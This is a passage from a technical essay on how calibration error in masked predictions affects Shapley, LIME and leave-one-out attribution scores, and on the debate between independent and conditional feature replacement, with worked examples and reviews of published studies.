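$$\beta - \beta^* = (Z^\top W Z)^{-1} Z^\top W \varepsilon,$$

where the first entry belongs to the intercept and the others to the scores. This is the same weighted regression, fitted to the errors instead of the predictions. If the classifier adds the same amount to every masked prediction, the intercept absorbs it and the scores stay the same. If it overshoots by 0.1 whenever fever is present, fever's score rises by 0.1.

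When the weights depend only on how many features are kept, the error in the gap $\beta_i - \beta_j$ is the weighted average error over kept sets with $i$ but not $j$, minus the weighted average error over kept sets with $j$ but not $i$. This error is at most $2e$, as for Shapley values. An error that depends only on the masking level again shifts every score equally, by the slope of a weighted straight-line fit of $e(k)$ against $k$. Errors at intermediate levels can affect this slope, and they cancel completely only for special weights, such as those of Kernel SHAP.

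In general, the error in a single LIME score is at most $e$ times the sum of the absolute entries in the feature's row of $A$. That sum is 2 when all kept sets count equally, which gives the limit of $2e$, but it can be larger when the regression uses a small random sample of kept sets. The Lasso step in the original procedure adds another risk, because a small error can determine whether a feature gets a score at all.

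### More sampling does not remove the error

Software usually estimates Shapley values from a random sample of orders in which to restore the features. The total error then has two parts:

$$\hat\phi - \phi^* = (\hat\phi - \phi) + A\varepsilon.$$

The first part is sampling noise, which shrinks in proportion to one over the square root of the number of orders. Sampling more orders therefore brings the estimate closer to $\phi$, the exact score for the classifier's actual outputs. It doesn't change the second part, the difference between $\phi$ and $\phi^*$, which doesn't depend on the sample. Using more masked inputs in LIME, or more draws in methods that average over random replacement values, has the same effect.

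The flu example has no sampling noise. Restoring fever raises the output by 0.3 in either order, so one order gives the exact score and any confidence interval computed from repeated samples has zero width. Suppose the fever-only prediction of 0.8 should have been 0.7. Restoring fever first should then have added 0.2, and averaging over the two orders gives corrected scores of 0.25 for fever and 0.15 for cough, instead of 0.3 and 0.1. An interval around 0.3 would miss the corrected fever score however many orders one sampled, because such intervals measure only the precision of the sampling, not calibration.

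### Overconfidence can reverse a ranking

Miscalibrated classifiers often have logits that are too large, which temperature scaling corrects. Even when all logits at one masking level are multiplied by the same factor, the effect on the probabilities depends on the logits as well as the masking level, because scaling changes large logits a lot and leaves a logit of zero unchanged.

This example uses a two-class problem with three features, where the logistic function turns one logit into a probability. The table shows corrected predictions and those of a classifier whose logits are four times too large when only one feature is kept.

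| Features kept | Corrected logit | Corrected probability | Overconfident logit | Overconfident probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 0.500 | 0 | 0.500 |
| 1 | 0.5 | 0.622 | 2 | 0.881 |
| 2 | 0 | 0.500 | 0 | 0.500 |
| 3 | 0 | 0.500 | 0 | 0.500 |
| 1 and 2 | 1.5 | 0.818 | 1.5 | 0.818 |
| 1 and 3 | 0.5 | 0.622 | 0.5 | 0.622 |
| 2 and 3 | 2 | 0.881 | 2 | 0.881 |
| All | 2.5 | 0.924 | 2.5 | 0.924 |

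Feature 2 does nothing alone but adds a lot in combination, and under the corrected predictions it gets the highest Shapley score:

$$\phi_2^* = \tfrac13(0.500 - 0.500) + \tfrac16(0.818 - 0.622) + \tfrac16(0.881 - 0.500) + \tfrac13(0.924 - 0.622) \approx 0.197.$$

The same calculation gives 0.129 for feature 1 and 0.099 for feature 3. The overconfident classifier changes one of the eight predictions, from 0.622 to 0.881. That prediction has weight ⅓ in feature 1's score and −⅙ in each of the other two, so feature 1's score rises by 0.086 and the others fall by 0.043 each. The scores for features 1, 2 and 3 become 0.215, 0.153 and 0.056, and feature 1 now ranks first.

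| Method | Masked predictions | Feature 1 | Feature 2 | Feature 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shapley | Corrected | 0.129 | 0.197 | 0.099 |
| Shapley | Single-feature logits × 4 | 0.215 | 0.153 | 0.056 |
| Shapley | All logits × 4 | 0.273 | 0.142 | 0.084 |
| LIME, equal weights | Corrected | 0.151 | 0.219 | 0.122 |
| LIME, equal weights | Single-feature logits × 4 | 0.216 | 0.155 | 0.057 |
| Leave-one-out | Corrected | 0.043 | 0.302 | 0.107 |
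| Leave-one-out | Single-feature logits × 4 | 0.043 | 0.302 | 0.107 |
| Shapley on logits | Corrected | 0.667 | 1.167 | 0.667 |
| Shapley on logits | Single-feature logits × 4 | 1.167 | 0.917 | 0.417 |

LIME reverses the same two features. Leave-one-out is unaffected because it never masks more than one feature, though any errors the model made with one feature masked would appear in full in its scores. Explaining logits instead of probabilities, as Sarpong and Commey do for multi-class models, doesn't prevent the reversal.

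Scoring with logits helps when the overconfidence is the same at every masking level. Multiplying all eight logits by 4 multiplies every logit-based score by 4 and keeps the order. The order of the probability-based scores still reverses, because feature 1 alone now raises the probability to 0.88 and feature 2 can raise it only slightly further. A single temperature for the whole classifier never changes the predicted class, but it can change which feature appears most important in probability-based scores.

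The example is artificial and doesn't show how often reversals happen, but its error is not extreme. A factor of about 2.3 on the single-feature logits is enough to reverse the ranking. With the factor of 4, the changed prediction has a Kullback-Leibler divergence of 0.22 from the corrected one, which is within the range of maximum calibration errors measured on image classifiers.

### How robust the methods are to errors

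Lin and colleagues showed that if no masked prediction is off by more than $e$, the vector of errors in all $d$ leave-one-out or Shapley scores has a Euclidean length of at most $2\sqrt{d}\,e$, the length it would have if every score were off by its limit of $2e$. Leave-one-out scores reach this bound if the full prediction is $e$ too high and every prediction with one feature masked is $e$ too low. With two or more features, the errors in Shapley scores always stay below the bound, because the prediction errors that would push one score to its limit conflict with those needed for another.

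A second bound uses $\|\varepsilon\|_2$, the square root of the sum of squared errors over all kept sets. The vector of score errors is no longer than $\|A\|_2\,\|\varepsilon\|_2$, where $\|A\|_2$ is the largest factor by which the matrix can stretch a vector. This factor is $\sqrt{d+1}$ for leave-one-out and $\sqrt{2/d}$ for Shapley values. With ten features these are about 3.3 and 0.45, so an error in a single masked prediction can change leave-one-out scores much more than Shapley values, provided it falls on one of the few predictions that leave-one-out uses.

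Lin and colleagues proved that Shapley values have the smallest factor of any linear method whose scores add up to $f_D(x) - f_\emptyset(x)$ and each stay within the range of that feature's contributions. The Banzhaf value, which averages a feature's contributions with equal weight on every kept set, does not meet the first condition but has a far smaller factor, $2^{1-d/2}$, or about 0.06 with ten features. If every masked prediction is off by at most $e$, then $\|\varepsilon\|_2$ is at most $2^{d/2}e$, and the vector of Banzhaf errors has length at most $2e$, however many features there are. Averaging over many kept sets reduces scattered errors, but a single Banzhaf score can still be off by the full $2e$ if the errors always shift that feature's contributions in the same direction.

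These bounds require some limit on the masked errors, and good behaviour on ordinary inputs doesn't supply one. Lin and colleagues compare two classifiers $f$ and $f'$ that differ by at most $\Delta$ on some region of inputs, for instance the realistic ones. Let $Q$ be the probability that an input lands in that region once the masking function has replaced the features outside $S$. Adapted to probabilities, which can differ by at most 1, their bound is

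$$|f_S(x) - f'_S(x)| \le Q\,\Delta + (1 - Q).$$

If $\Delta$ is 0.01 and 90% of the masked inputs are realistic, the masked predictions differ by at most 0.109. If none are realistic, the limit is 1, which holds for any two classifiers.

They tested this with two logistic regressions on four features, of which the first two always had the same value. One classifier had a coefficient of 5 on feature 1 and 0 on feature 2. The other had these coefficients swapped, so both returned identical probabilities on every record that could occur. But their Shapley scores differed widely when fixed values or values from random rows replaced the masked features. For the input (1, 1, 0, 0) with zeros as replacements, feature 1 gets 0.493 and feature 2 gets zero under the first classifier, and the reverse under the second. The scores nearly agreed when the replacements were consistent with the kept features,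 because keeping either of the first two features then determines the other.

An adversary can exploit this freedom to hide a model's reliance on a sensitive feature from LIME and SHAP. The same freedom means that perfect calibration on full records does not limit the errors in the scores, since both classifiers in the experiment are equally well calibrated on those records.

Lin and colleagues conclude that bringing a model closer to its correct form brings its attributions closer to those of the correct model. Their theorem supports this in that the bound on attribution error shrinks as the largest prediction error shrinks, but the actual error may not fall with every correction. If all masked predictions are 0.1 too high, leave-one-out and Shapley scores are exactly right, and correcting only some of the predictions would make them worse. Lin and colleagues also warn that their bounds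 describe the worst case and are often far too pessimistic.

They also prove a separate bound on how much the scores change when the input changes slightly. This bound is proportional to the classifier's steepness, its largest change in output per unit change in input. In a test with logistic regression, multiplying the coefficients by factors from 0.05 to 2 changed the sensitivity of the Shapley scores proportionally. Weight decay, a training penalty that discourages large weights, made the scores more stable on a table of wine ratings and on several image datasets. Scaling the coefficients of a logistic regression has much the same effect as changing its temperature. A higher temperature can therefore make scores more stable even where it makes the probabilities less accurate, so stability is weak evidence that a correction has reduced the error $A\varepsilon$.

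### Calibration error in global scores

The results so far concern errors on individual inputs, which nobody can observe because calibration is a property of groups of inputs. Global scores average over a dataset, and Decker and colleagues derived an exact relation between these scores and calibration error. They start from the predictive power $v(S)$, with cross-entropy as the loss.

The derivation begins with all inputs that receive the same masked output $q = f_S(X)$. Let $p = P(Y \mid f_S(X) = q)$ be the true label frequencies among them. Their average loss is

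$$-\sum_k p_k \log q_k = -\sum_k p_k \log p_k + \sum_k p_k \log \frac{p_k}{q_k}.$$

The first term on the right is the uncertainty about the label that remains once the output is known. The second is the Kullback-Leibler divergence from $p$ to $q$. Averaged over all outputs, the first term becomes $H(Y) - I(f_S(X), Y)$ and the second becomes the KL calibration error. This gives the standard decomposition of the expected loss, applied to masked predictions.

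Now suppose the fully masked output is one constant list of probabilities. It carries no information about the label, and its calibration error is the divergence from the overall class frequencies $P_Y$ to that list. Its loss is therefore $H(Y) + D_{\mathrm{KL}}(P_Y \,\|\, f_\emptyset)$. Subtracting the loss for $S$ gives Theorem 3.2 of Decker and colleagues:

$$v(S) = \underbrace{D_{\mathrm{KL}}(P_Y \,\|\, f_\emptyset)}_{\text{baseline bias}} + \underbrace{I(f_S(X), Y)}_{\text{information}} - \underbrace{\mathrm{CE}_{\mathrm{KL}}(f_S)}_{\text{calibration error}}.$$

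If the classifier is perfectly calibrated for every kept set, the first and last terms are zero and $v(S) = I(f_S(X), Y)$ (Corollary 3.3). Earlier work had proved this identity for the ideal classifier that knows the true label probabilities, and the corollary extends it to any classifier calibrated under masking.

The theorem depends on the constant fully masked output. Zeros, column means and special tokens satisfy this condition, because masking everything turns all inputs into the same input. Blurring doesn't, since two blurred photographs are still different photographs. Without the condition, the correct formula is

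$$v(S) = \mathrm{CE}_{\mathrm{KL}}(f_\emptyset) - I(f_\emptyset(X), Y) + I(f_S(X), Y) - \mathrm{CE}_{\mathrm{KL}}(f_S).$$

Suppose a classifier chooses between two equally common classes. On fully blurred images it gives its preferred class a probability of 0.8 and is right 80% of the time. On sharp images it gives 0.95 and is right 95% of the time, so it is calibrated on both. The loss falls from 0.50 on blurred images to 0.20 on sharp ones, so the predictive power of the full image is 0.30. Corollary 3.3 would give 0.49, because it also counts the information that was already in the blurred image. Theorem 3.2 as stated would give 0.72, because its baseline term is 0.22 on every blurred image.

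This problem doesn't affect global Shapley scores, because they depend on differences $v(S \cup \{i\}) - v(S)$, and the two terms for the fully masked input are the same for every $S$, so they cancel. With any kind of masking, a feature's global score is the Shapley average of its contributions to the information minus the Shapley average of its contributions to the calibration error. A feature therefore loses credit if keeping it tends to worsen the classifier's calibration, and gains credit if keeping it tends to improve it.

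Calibration error on masked inputs can change a global feature ranking, as a two-feature example shows. Let the information in the predictions be 0.15 with fever alone, 0.10 with cough alone and 0.22 with both. If all masked predictions are calibrated, the Shapley scores are 0.135 for fever and 0.085 for cough. Now let the fever-only predictions have a calibration error of 0.12, with no error elsewhere. The predictive power of fever alone drops to 0.03, and the scores become 0.075 for fever and 0.145 for cough. Fever now ranks below cough, although the information in the predictions has not changed.

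By the same telescoping argument, if the calibration error depends only on the masking level, every global score shifts by the same amount, $(\mathrm{CE}_{\mathrm{KL}}(f_\emptyset) - \mathrm{CE}_{\mathrm{KL}}(f_D))/d$, and the ranking doesn't change. Whether the global ranking is wrong therefore depends on how the error varies between kept sets of the same size. A plot of calibration error against masking level can't show this variation because it pools those sets.

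The theorem shows exactly where the loss comes from. Whether the calibration term is a distortion depends on what the score should describe. The term belongs in a score of how well this classifier performs with certain features masked, since the loss is real, but it should be removed from a score of how much information the classifier extracts from those features.

### The bound for a single explanation

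For local scores, Decker and colleagues offer a bound, Theorem 3.4. Let $\phi^*(x)$ be the scores that the classifier would yield if it were perfectly calibrated for every kept set, and let $\mathrm{CE}^{\max}$ be the largest KL calibration error over all kept sets. With probability at least $1 - \delta$,

$$\frac{1}{d}\,\|\phi(x) - \phi^*(x)\|_2^2 \le 2\,\mathrm{CE}^{\max} + \sqrt{8 \log(1/\delta)}.$$

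The bound can't hold for the scores of an arbitrary calibrated model, because the useless model that returns 0.3 for every patient is calibrated too. The bound makes sense if "perfectly calibrated" means that $f^*_S(x)$ is the true frequency of the explained class among inputs that receive the same masked output as $x$. The probability $1 - \delta$ then refers to drawing $x$ at random from the data.

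At the usual 95% confidence, $\delta$ is 0.05 and the second term is about 4.9. Shapley scores of a probability lie between −1 and 1, so two scores can differ by at most 2 and the mean squared gap cannot exceed 4. The bound therefore gives no information at this confidence level, even for a classifier with no calibration error. For such a classifier, the bound drops below 4 only when the confidence is below about 86%, and below 1 only when the confidence is below about 12%. In the three-feature example, the top two features changed places with a mean squared gap of just 0.004.

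The first term is informative, and a short derivation recovers it for Shapley values. By Pinsker's inequality, the squared error in one class's probability is at most half the Kullback-Leibler divergence. Averaged over the data, the squared error $\varepsilon_S^2$ is therefore at most $\mathrm{CE}^{\max}/2$ for every kept set. The square of an average is no larger than the average of the squares, and $(a - b)^2 \le 2a^2 + 2b^2$. Applied to the Shapley formula, these inequalities give

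$$\mathbb{E}\Bigl(\frac{1}{d}\,\|\phi(X) - \phi^*(X)\|_2^2\Bigr) \le 2\,\mathrm{CE}^{\max}.$$

The uninformative term comes from the step from this average to a single input. That step uses Hoeffding's inequality, which limits how far a bounded random quantity can exceed its mean but works poorly for a single observation. For one quantity between 0 and 4, it gives exactly $\sqrt{8\log(1/\delta)}$. Because the gap can't be negative, Markov's inequality also applies, and it gives $2\,\mathrm{CE}^{\max}/\delta$. At 95% confidence this is $40\,\mathrm{CE}^{\max}$, which falls below 4 once the largest calibration error is below 0.1 and goes to zero as the classifier becomes calibrated. The theorem's link between calibration and local scores is therefore sound, although the published bound obscures it.

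Even the improved bound is too loose to guarantee that features are ranked correctly. If the largest calibration error is 0.01, about what ReCalX reaches on many image classifiers, the mean squared gap is at most 0.02 on average. This allows a typical error of 0.14 per score. The scores for an image cut into 100 patches sum to at most 1, so they average at most 0.01, and the bound permits errors much larger than that.

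Decker and colleagues state in their abstract that they prove miscalibration directly undermines both local and global explanation quality. An upper bound cannot prove this, because it only limits how much damage miscalibration can do. There may be no damage at all, for example when the error depends only on the masking level and is the same with no features masked as with all of them masked.

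## The case for explaining the model's outputs as they are

The formula $\phi - \phi^* = A\varepsilon$ compares each masked prediction with a corrected one, but some researchers argue that there is nothing to correct. A classifier is a function with an output for every input it accepts, including a photograph covered in black squares or a patient record full of column means, and an output of 0.9 on such an input is a fact about the classifier. On this view, the corrected prediction $f^*_S(x)$ is $f_S(x)$ itself, every $\varepsilon_S$ is zero, and the only error left in the scores is sampling noise.

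Attribution scores should be based on the model's own outputs for masked inputs, however badly calibrated those outputs are. Calibration measures how closely the model's predicted probabilities match actual outcomes, whereas attribution scores are supposed to describe the function the model computes. If ResNet-50 labels half-blackened photographs as crossword puzzles, a faithful explanation of ResNet-50 should reflect that.

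The main arguments for this position come from a related dispute over which values should replace the masked features. Independent replacement, also called interventional or marginal, draws values from the data without regard to the kept features. Conditional replacement, also called observational, draws values that fit the kept features. The two methods agree when the features are independent, which is rare in real data.

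### The copied feature

Janzing, Minorics and Blöbaum (2019), in *Feature relevance quantification in explainable AI*, made the case with a model that takes two features and returns the first, $f(x_1, x_2) = x_1$. In the data, $x_2$ always equals $x_1$. Suppose both are 1 or −1 with equal probability, so their mean is 0, and we want to explain the output at (1, 1).

| | Zero as stand-in | Independent replacement | Conditional replacement |
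|---|---|---|---|
| Neither kept | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Only $x_1$ kept | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Only $x_2$ kept | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Both kept | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Shapley score of $x_1$ | 1 | 1 | ½ |
| Shapley score of $x_2$ | 0 | 0 | ½ |

The masked predictions differ only when $x_2$ alone is kept. Under conditional replacement, $x_2 = 1$ implies $x_1 = 1$, so the model returns 1 and $x_2$ gets half the credit, even though the model never uses it.

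Janzing and colleagues blame a confusion between observing a value and setting it. Fever and cough often have a common cause, so learning that a patient has a fever changes what one expects about the cough. But the classifier's input fields are not the patient's symptoms. Someone can type a fever into the record and leave the cough field alone. To find out what the fever field does to the output, one sets it and lets the other fields vary as they usually do. In the notation of Judea Pearl's theory of causality, where "do" marks a value that someone sets,

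$$\mathbb{E}\bigl(f(X) \mid do(X_S = x_S)\bigr) = \mathbb{E}\bigl(f(x_S, X_{D \setminus S})\bigr).$$

The right-hand side is independent replacement, which removes the dependence between the kept and masked features but preserves the dependences among the masked features. The derivation assumes only that a program's inputs cause its output, so it requires no medical knowledge.

Lundberg and Lee defined SHAP's masked prediction by conditional replacement, but used independent replacement as an approximation because conditional distributions are hard to estimate. Janzing and colleagues argue that independent replacement gives the right quantity, and that attempts to improve the approximation make the explanations worse.

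Sundararajan and Najmi (2019) reached a similar conclusion from axioms in *The Many Shapley Values for Model Explanation*. Shapley's zero-score condition applies to the masked predictions. Under conditional replacement, a feature can change those predictions, as $x_2$ does, even if the function doesn't depend on it. They therefore imposed a condition on the function itself, called Dummy, which requires a score of zero for any feature that never changes the function's output. In their test on a linear model of diabetes progression that used three of ten available features, conditional replacement gave nonzero scores to the other seven.

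It can also get the direction of an effect wrong. Take their function $f(x, y) = 100x + y$ and three equally common records, (1, 1), (1, 0) and (0, 1). Moving from (1, 0) to (1, 1) raises the output from 100 to 101 but lowers the score of $y$ from 16.1 to −7.9. In these data $y = 0$ occurs only alongside $x = 1$, so $y = 0$ gets credit for the large contribution of $x$.

Sundararajan and Najmi's alternative, Baseline Shapley, takes every replacement value from one reference record. They proved that, under some technical conditions, it is the only method that satisfies Dummy, linearity, symmetry and two further requirements: changing a feature's units must not change its score, and raising a feature must not lower its score if the function increases with that feature. The theorem doesn't determine which reference to use, which they count as useful flexibility. For someone refused a loan, the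 reference could be an applicant of the same age, so that age gets a score of zero and the explanation covers only what the person refused can change.

### True to the model or true to the data

In *True to the Model or True to the Data?* (2020), Chen, Janizek and colleagues, including SHAP co-author Lundberg, argued that the choice between independent and conditional replacement depends on the application. They described independent replacement as "true to the model" and conditional replacement as "true to the data".

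The difference is easy to see in a linear model with coefficients $\beta_i$ and feature means $\mu_i$, where independent replacement gives

$$\phi_i = \beta_i (x_i - \mu_i).$$

Conditional replacement spreads credit over correlated features. Chen and colleagues fitted a linear model of five-year mortality to survey data on 25,535 people, using age, income, blood pressure and waist circumference but not body mass index. Body mass index got no credit under independent replacement, but it did under conditional replacement because it correlates with features in the model.

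They then considered a loan applicant who wants to know why a bank's model rejected them. Using a logistic regression on data from the lender LendingClub, they ranked each applicant's features by score and set up to ten of them to their means, starting with the highest-ranked. The predicted log odds of default fell much faster when the features were ranked using independent replacement.

This result is weaker evidence than it looks. In a logistic regression, setting one feature to its mean changes the log odds by exactly $\beta_i (x_i - \mu_i)$, which is also the feature's score under independent replacement on that scale. The test therefore checks the method against its own definition. So do the experiments of Janzing and colleagues, who measured both kinds of score against $\beta_i (x_i - \mu_i)$ in linear models and found smaller errors for independent replacement. These experiments illustrate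 what being true to the model means, but they can't show that it is the right goal.

Chen and colleagues used an example from cancer biology to argue for being true to the data. They took the measured activity of 1,000 genes in leukaemia patients and simulated a drug response that depended on 40 of them. They then fitted a Lasso, which tends to select one gene from a correlated group and ignore the rest. Ranking the genes by conditional scores recovered more of the 40 than ranking by independent scores. Conditional scores therefore suit a biologist looking for genes to test, who has little interest in which gene the Lasso picked from a group.

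Even here, one can keep independent replacement and change the model. An Elastic Net, a regression that shares weight among correlated features, recovered about as many of the genes with independent replacement as the conditional calculation did. Tuning and fitting the Elastic Net took seconds, while the conditional calculation took six hours. Chen and colleagues concluded that being true to the model is best for most applications, where the aim is to explain the model itself.

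Researchers still disagree about which version is standard. *Statistical Inference and Learning for Shapley Additive Explanations (SHAP)* (2026) calls the independent version dominant and notes that the most widely used software computes it. *We Need Explanation Cards to Connect Explanation Algorithms to the Real World* (2026) also calls it the most common. But according to *Computing Conditional Shapley Values Using Tabular Foundation Models* (2026), the conditional version has become standard. A "SHAP value" without further details is therefore ambiguous, which is why Sarpong and Commey want studies to report how they represented absent features.

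### Inputs that never occur

The main objection to independent replacement is that it evaluates models on impossible inputs. Hooker and Mentch (2019), in *Please Stop Permuting Features*, studied permutation importance, a global score calculated by shuffling one column of the data and measuring how much the model's loss rises. Like independent replacement in SHAP, shuffling can produce impossible inputs, such as a record that lists a man as pregnant.

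In one simulation, the outcome was a weighted sum of ten features plus a little noise, so the correct ranking was known. When the features were independent, random forests, neural networks and linear models all ranked them correctly. When two of the features had a correlation of 0.9, the forests and neural networks ranked that pair above three other features with the same weight, and often above one with a weight 20% larger. The linear models still ranked all the features correctly.

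The forests went wrong because of how trees extrapolate. Suppose the outcome depends only on $x_1$, and $x_2$ closely follows $x_1$. No training example combines a high $x_1$ with a low $x_2$, so a tree's prediction for that combination is an average over examples where both are high or examples where both are low, depending on where its splits fall. Changing $x_2$ alone can then change the prediction a lot. The neural networks' predictions in such regions varied widely from one training run to the next.

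A defender of the model-centred view can accept all of this. Hooker and Mentch judged the rankings against the process that generated the data, but the fitted forest does respond to $x_2$ in those empty regions, and the score correctly reflects this. Their bicycle-rental example shows that explaining a model and explaining the data can produce different rankings. Shuffling temperature made a trained forest's predictions much worse, so temperature ranked high. When they retrained the forest on the shuffled data, temperature ranked low. The original forest relied on temperature, but another could predict rentals almost as well without it.

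The remaining objection is that what the classifier would do with a patient who cannot exist may not be relevant to explaining its prediction for a real one. Kumar, Venkatasubramanian and colleagues (2020), in *Problems with Shapley-value-based explanations as feature importance measures*, support this objection with a dataset whose third feature is the product of the first two. Keeping the first two and drawing the third independently breaks that rule almost every time, so the model is run on inputs it has learned little about. A model can also behave differently on masked inputs than on ordinary ones, so an explanation built from its masked outputs can mislead people about its ordinary decisions.

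In *Trustworthy Feature Importance Avoids Unrestricted Permutations*, Borgonovo, Cappelli and colleagues (2026) argue that SHAP suffers from the same extrapolation errors. They repeated Hooker and Mentch's simulation and came close to the correct importances by restricting the shuffled values to plausible ones.

Conditional replacement avoids impossible inputs, but its scores depend on which features one lists. Kumar and colleagues therefore call the choice between conditional and independent replacement a catch-22. Take the product $f = x_A x_B$ at (1, 1), where $x_A$ and $x_B$ are independent with mean 0. Both methods give each feature a score of ½. Now add a column $x_C$ that copies $x_B$ and that the model ignores. Under conditional replacement, $x_A$ rises to ⅔, while $x_B$ and $x_C$ get ⅙ each. The model has not changed, but $x_A$ now appears four times as important as $x_B$. Independent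 replacement still gives $x_A$ and $x_B$ ½ each, and gives $x_C$ 0.

Kumar and colleagues inferred that Shapley values are ill-suited as a general measure of importance. Chen and colleagues answered that each version is meaningful when used for the right purpose. That reply addresses the supposed contradiction, but it doesn't make a model's behaviour on impossible inputs more relevant to an ordinary prediction.

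Two of the three original advocates later conceded much of the point. In *Manifold Restricted Interventional Shapley Values* (2023), Taufiq, Blöbaum and Minorics still hold that setting a feature is the correct way to fix it, but they argue that a model is characterised mainly by its behaviour on realistic inputs. They keep independent replacement but discard unrealistic combinations. When one feature is an exact copy of another, this loses the result that motivated the original argument. With $x_2 = 1$ kept, the only realistic value for $x_1$ is 1, so the masked prediction is 1 and each feature gets ½ again.

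### Where this view works and where it doesn't

Explaining the outputs as they are suits people who want to debug the model. Suppose an auditor has to check whether a lender's model uses an applicant's sex. Sundararajan and Najmi warn that conditional scores can raise a false alarm, because a feature the model doesn't use may still get credit. Under independent replacement, a nonzero score that isn't due to sampling noise proves that the model responds to the feature. A zero score is weaker evidence that the model ignores the feature, since positive and negative contributions can cancel.

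But the auditor may also want to know whether the lender's decisions track sex through another feature, such as occupation. Independent replacement still gives sex a score of zero if the model never uses it directly. Chen and colleagues suggest conditional scores for detecting such proxies, though they point out that a simple correlation analysis can also find them.

The view also makes sense for systems that receive incomplete or corrupted inputs in normal use. If a hospital's software fills every blank cough field with the column mean, a record with a masked cough field is an ordinary input, and the classifier's output on it affects patients. If that output is miscalibrated, the classifier is at fault, and the explanation should show the fault.

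The scores are less useful as advice. Kumar and colleagues give the example $f(x) = 2 - (x - 1)^2$, where $x$ has a standard normal distribution. At $x = 1$ the output is 2 and the average output is 0, so the single feature scores 2. A person might take this positive score as a reason to increase $x$, but any change to $x$ would lower the output. Independent and conditional replacement are equivalent when there is only one feature, so choosing between them can't fix this problem.

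It is also unclear how much the choice helps people make decisions. In *Rethinking XAI Evaluation*, Oliveira e Silva, Jesus and colleagues (2026) showed eight versions of Shapley values to 37 participants, including professional fraud analysts, over 3,735 case reviews. No version made their decisions more accurate, though conditional explanations raised their confidence. Participants gave the best clarity ratings to explanations that drew each masked feature separately from its own column, and the worst to those that replaced masked features with zero. These results favour one form of independent replacement for readability, but a clear explanation can still be wrong.

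This view is least useful to someone who wants to know what evidence supports a diagnosis. Suppose a record contains two thermometer readings that always agree, and the classifier uses only one. The unused reading scores zero, although it is an equally good sign of flu. With scans, the masking itself can produce misleading scores. Black patches pushed Sridhar and colleagues' tumour classifier towards "healthy". If each patch lowered the tumour probability by 0.02 whatever it covered, every patch would get an extra 0.02 of credit for the tumour, even where it covered only empty background. These scores would describe the classifier correctly, but a radiologist who read them as evidence would see signs of a tumour where the scan shows none.

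## The case for plausible replacements and for training on masked inputs

The radiologist in the last example needs masked predictions that depend on the evidence in a scan and not on the mask. One way to get them is to fill the masked region with content that could plausibly have been there, so that the classifier never receives an input unlike its training data. Another is to train the classifier on masked inputs too. Both methods lead to the same prediction under ideal conditions, but in practice they have different drawbacks and fail in different ways.

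### Conditional replacement

Conditional replacement averages the classifier's outputs over values that fit the kept features:

$$f_S(x) = \mathbb{E}\bigl(f(X) \mid X_S = x_S\bigr).$$

With plausible replacements, the classifier runs only on realistic inputs, so its behaviour elsewhere cannot affect the scores. In *Shapley explainability on the data manifold*, Frye, de Mijolla and colleagues (2020) trained a network on US census data to predict whether a person earned more than 50,000 dollars. They then fine-tuned a copy with a penalty for any change in output when only the recorded sex changed. The copy made the same prediction as the original for 98.5% of people and was just as accurate. Under independent replacement, the copy's global score for sex was zero. Under conditional replacement, the two networks got similar scores because they made nearly the same predictions on real people.

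Someone who wants to explain the outputs as they are could reply that zero is correct, since the copy no longer responds to that column. Another experiment by Frye and colleagues is harder to answer. They generated 10,000 records with 20 features each. In 99% of the records, all 20 features were noisy readings of one hidden value, 0 or 1. In the rest, the first five features took the opposite value. An isolation forest, an algorithm that flags unusual records, separated the two groups perfectly. A correct explanation of a flagged record should give those five features the highest scores. Explanations based on independent replacement failed this test a quarter of the time with very little noise and two thirds of the time at the highest noise level. Conditional replacement made far fewer errors.

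The replacement values caused the failures. Splicing values from random rows into a record mixes zeros and ones, which makes the record an outlier even when the kept features are normal. The forest then flags the spliced record, and the scores attribute the result to whichever features the explainer happened to keep.

Conditional replacement also has an attractive limit. Suppose the classifier returns the true label probabilities, $f(x) = P(Y \mid X = x)$. Averaging these over the masked features gives

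$$\mathbb{E}\bigl(P(Y \mid X) \mid X_S = x_S\bigr) = P(Y \mid X_S = x_S),$$

the label distribution given the kept features, so the calibration error is zero for every kept set. Frye and colleagues checked a consequence of this on a survey of drug use. A random forest predicted from ten yes-or-no answers whether a person had taken LSD. They also trained 1,024 separate forests, one for each subset of the answers, and measured how much accuracy each answer added on average. These gains agreed with the original forest's global scores under conditional replacement.

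A classifier that is only calibrated on full records doesn't have this property. Suppose half of all patients have a fever and, independently, half have a cough. For patients without a cough, the classifier returns a flu probability of 0.3 whether or not they have a fever, but the true frequency of flu is 0.5 with a fever and 0.1 without. For patients with a cough, it correctly returns 0.8 with a fever and 0.6 without. It is calibrated, since 30% of the patients who get 0.3 have flu. When the cough feature is masked for a patient with a fever, exact conditional replacement returns the average of 0.3 and 0.8, which is 0.55, but 65% of patients with a fever have flu. Realistic replacement values remove the errors that strange inputs cause, but not the classifier's other errors.

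### Estimating the conditional average

Exact conditional replacement is possible only for small tables with few distinct values, such as the drug survey, where one can look up every row that matches the kept features. For other data, Frye and colleagues proposed two estimators.

One is a generative model of the data, based on a variational autoencoder. The autoencoder has an encoder network, which turns a record into a short random code, and a decoder network, which turns the code back into a record. Frye and colleagues added a masked encoder, which takes only the kept features and is trained to produce the codes the ordinary encoder would produce from the full record. To compute a masked prediction, one draws codes from the masked encoder, decodes them into full records, runs the classifier on each and averages the outputs.

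The other estimator, a surrogate, skips the records. It is a network $g$ that reads the kept features, with −1 in place of each masked one, and learns to predict the classifier's output on the full record:

$$\min_g \; \mathbb{E}\,\bigl|f(X) - g(X_S)\bigr|^2.$$

The constant that minimises an average squared error is the mean, so the best possible $g$ is exactly the conditional average. The same squared error also measures how good any estimate is:

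| Data | Independent replacement | Generative model | Surrogate | Best possible |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Drug survey | 0.0634 | 0.0536 | 0.0441 | 0.0436 |
| Abalone (shellfish) | 0.0647 | 0.0293 | 0.0200 | unknown |
| Census | 0.0344 | 0.0300 | 0.0250 | unknown |
| Handwritten digits | 0.0448 | 0.0257 | 0.0121 | unknown |

No estimator can reach zero, because the kept features don't determine the classifier's output. The excess over the best possible value is the mean squared error of the masked predictions themselves. On the drug survey, a typical masked prediction is therefore off by about 0.14 under independent replacement, 0.10 with the generative model and 0.02 with the surrogate. Part of the surrogate's lead comes from being trained to minimise the quantity in the table. The surrogate also needed about a tenth as many model evaluations. However, each classifier needs its own surrogate,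 while one generative model can serve every classifier trained on the same data.

The choice of replacement values changes attribution scores in practice. *From Abstract to Actionable* (2025) compares zeros, column means, uniform draws, random rows and conditional draws on housing data, and reports that they produce significantly different distributions of Shapley scores.

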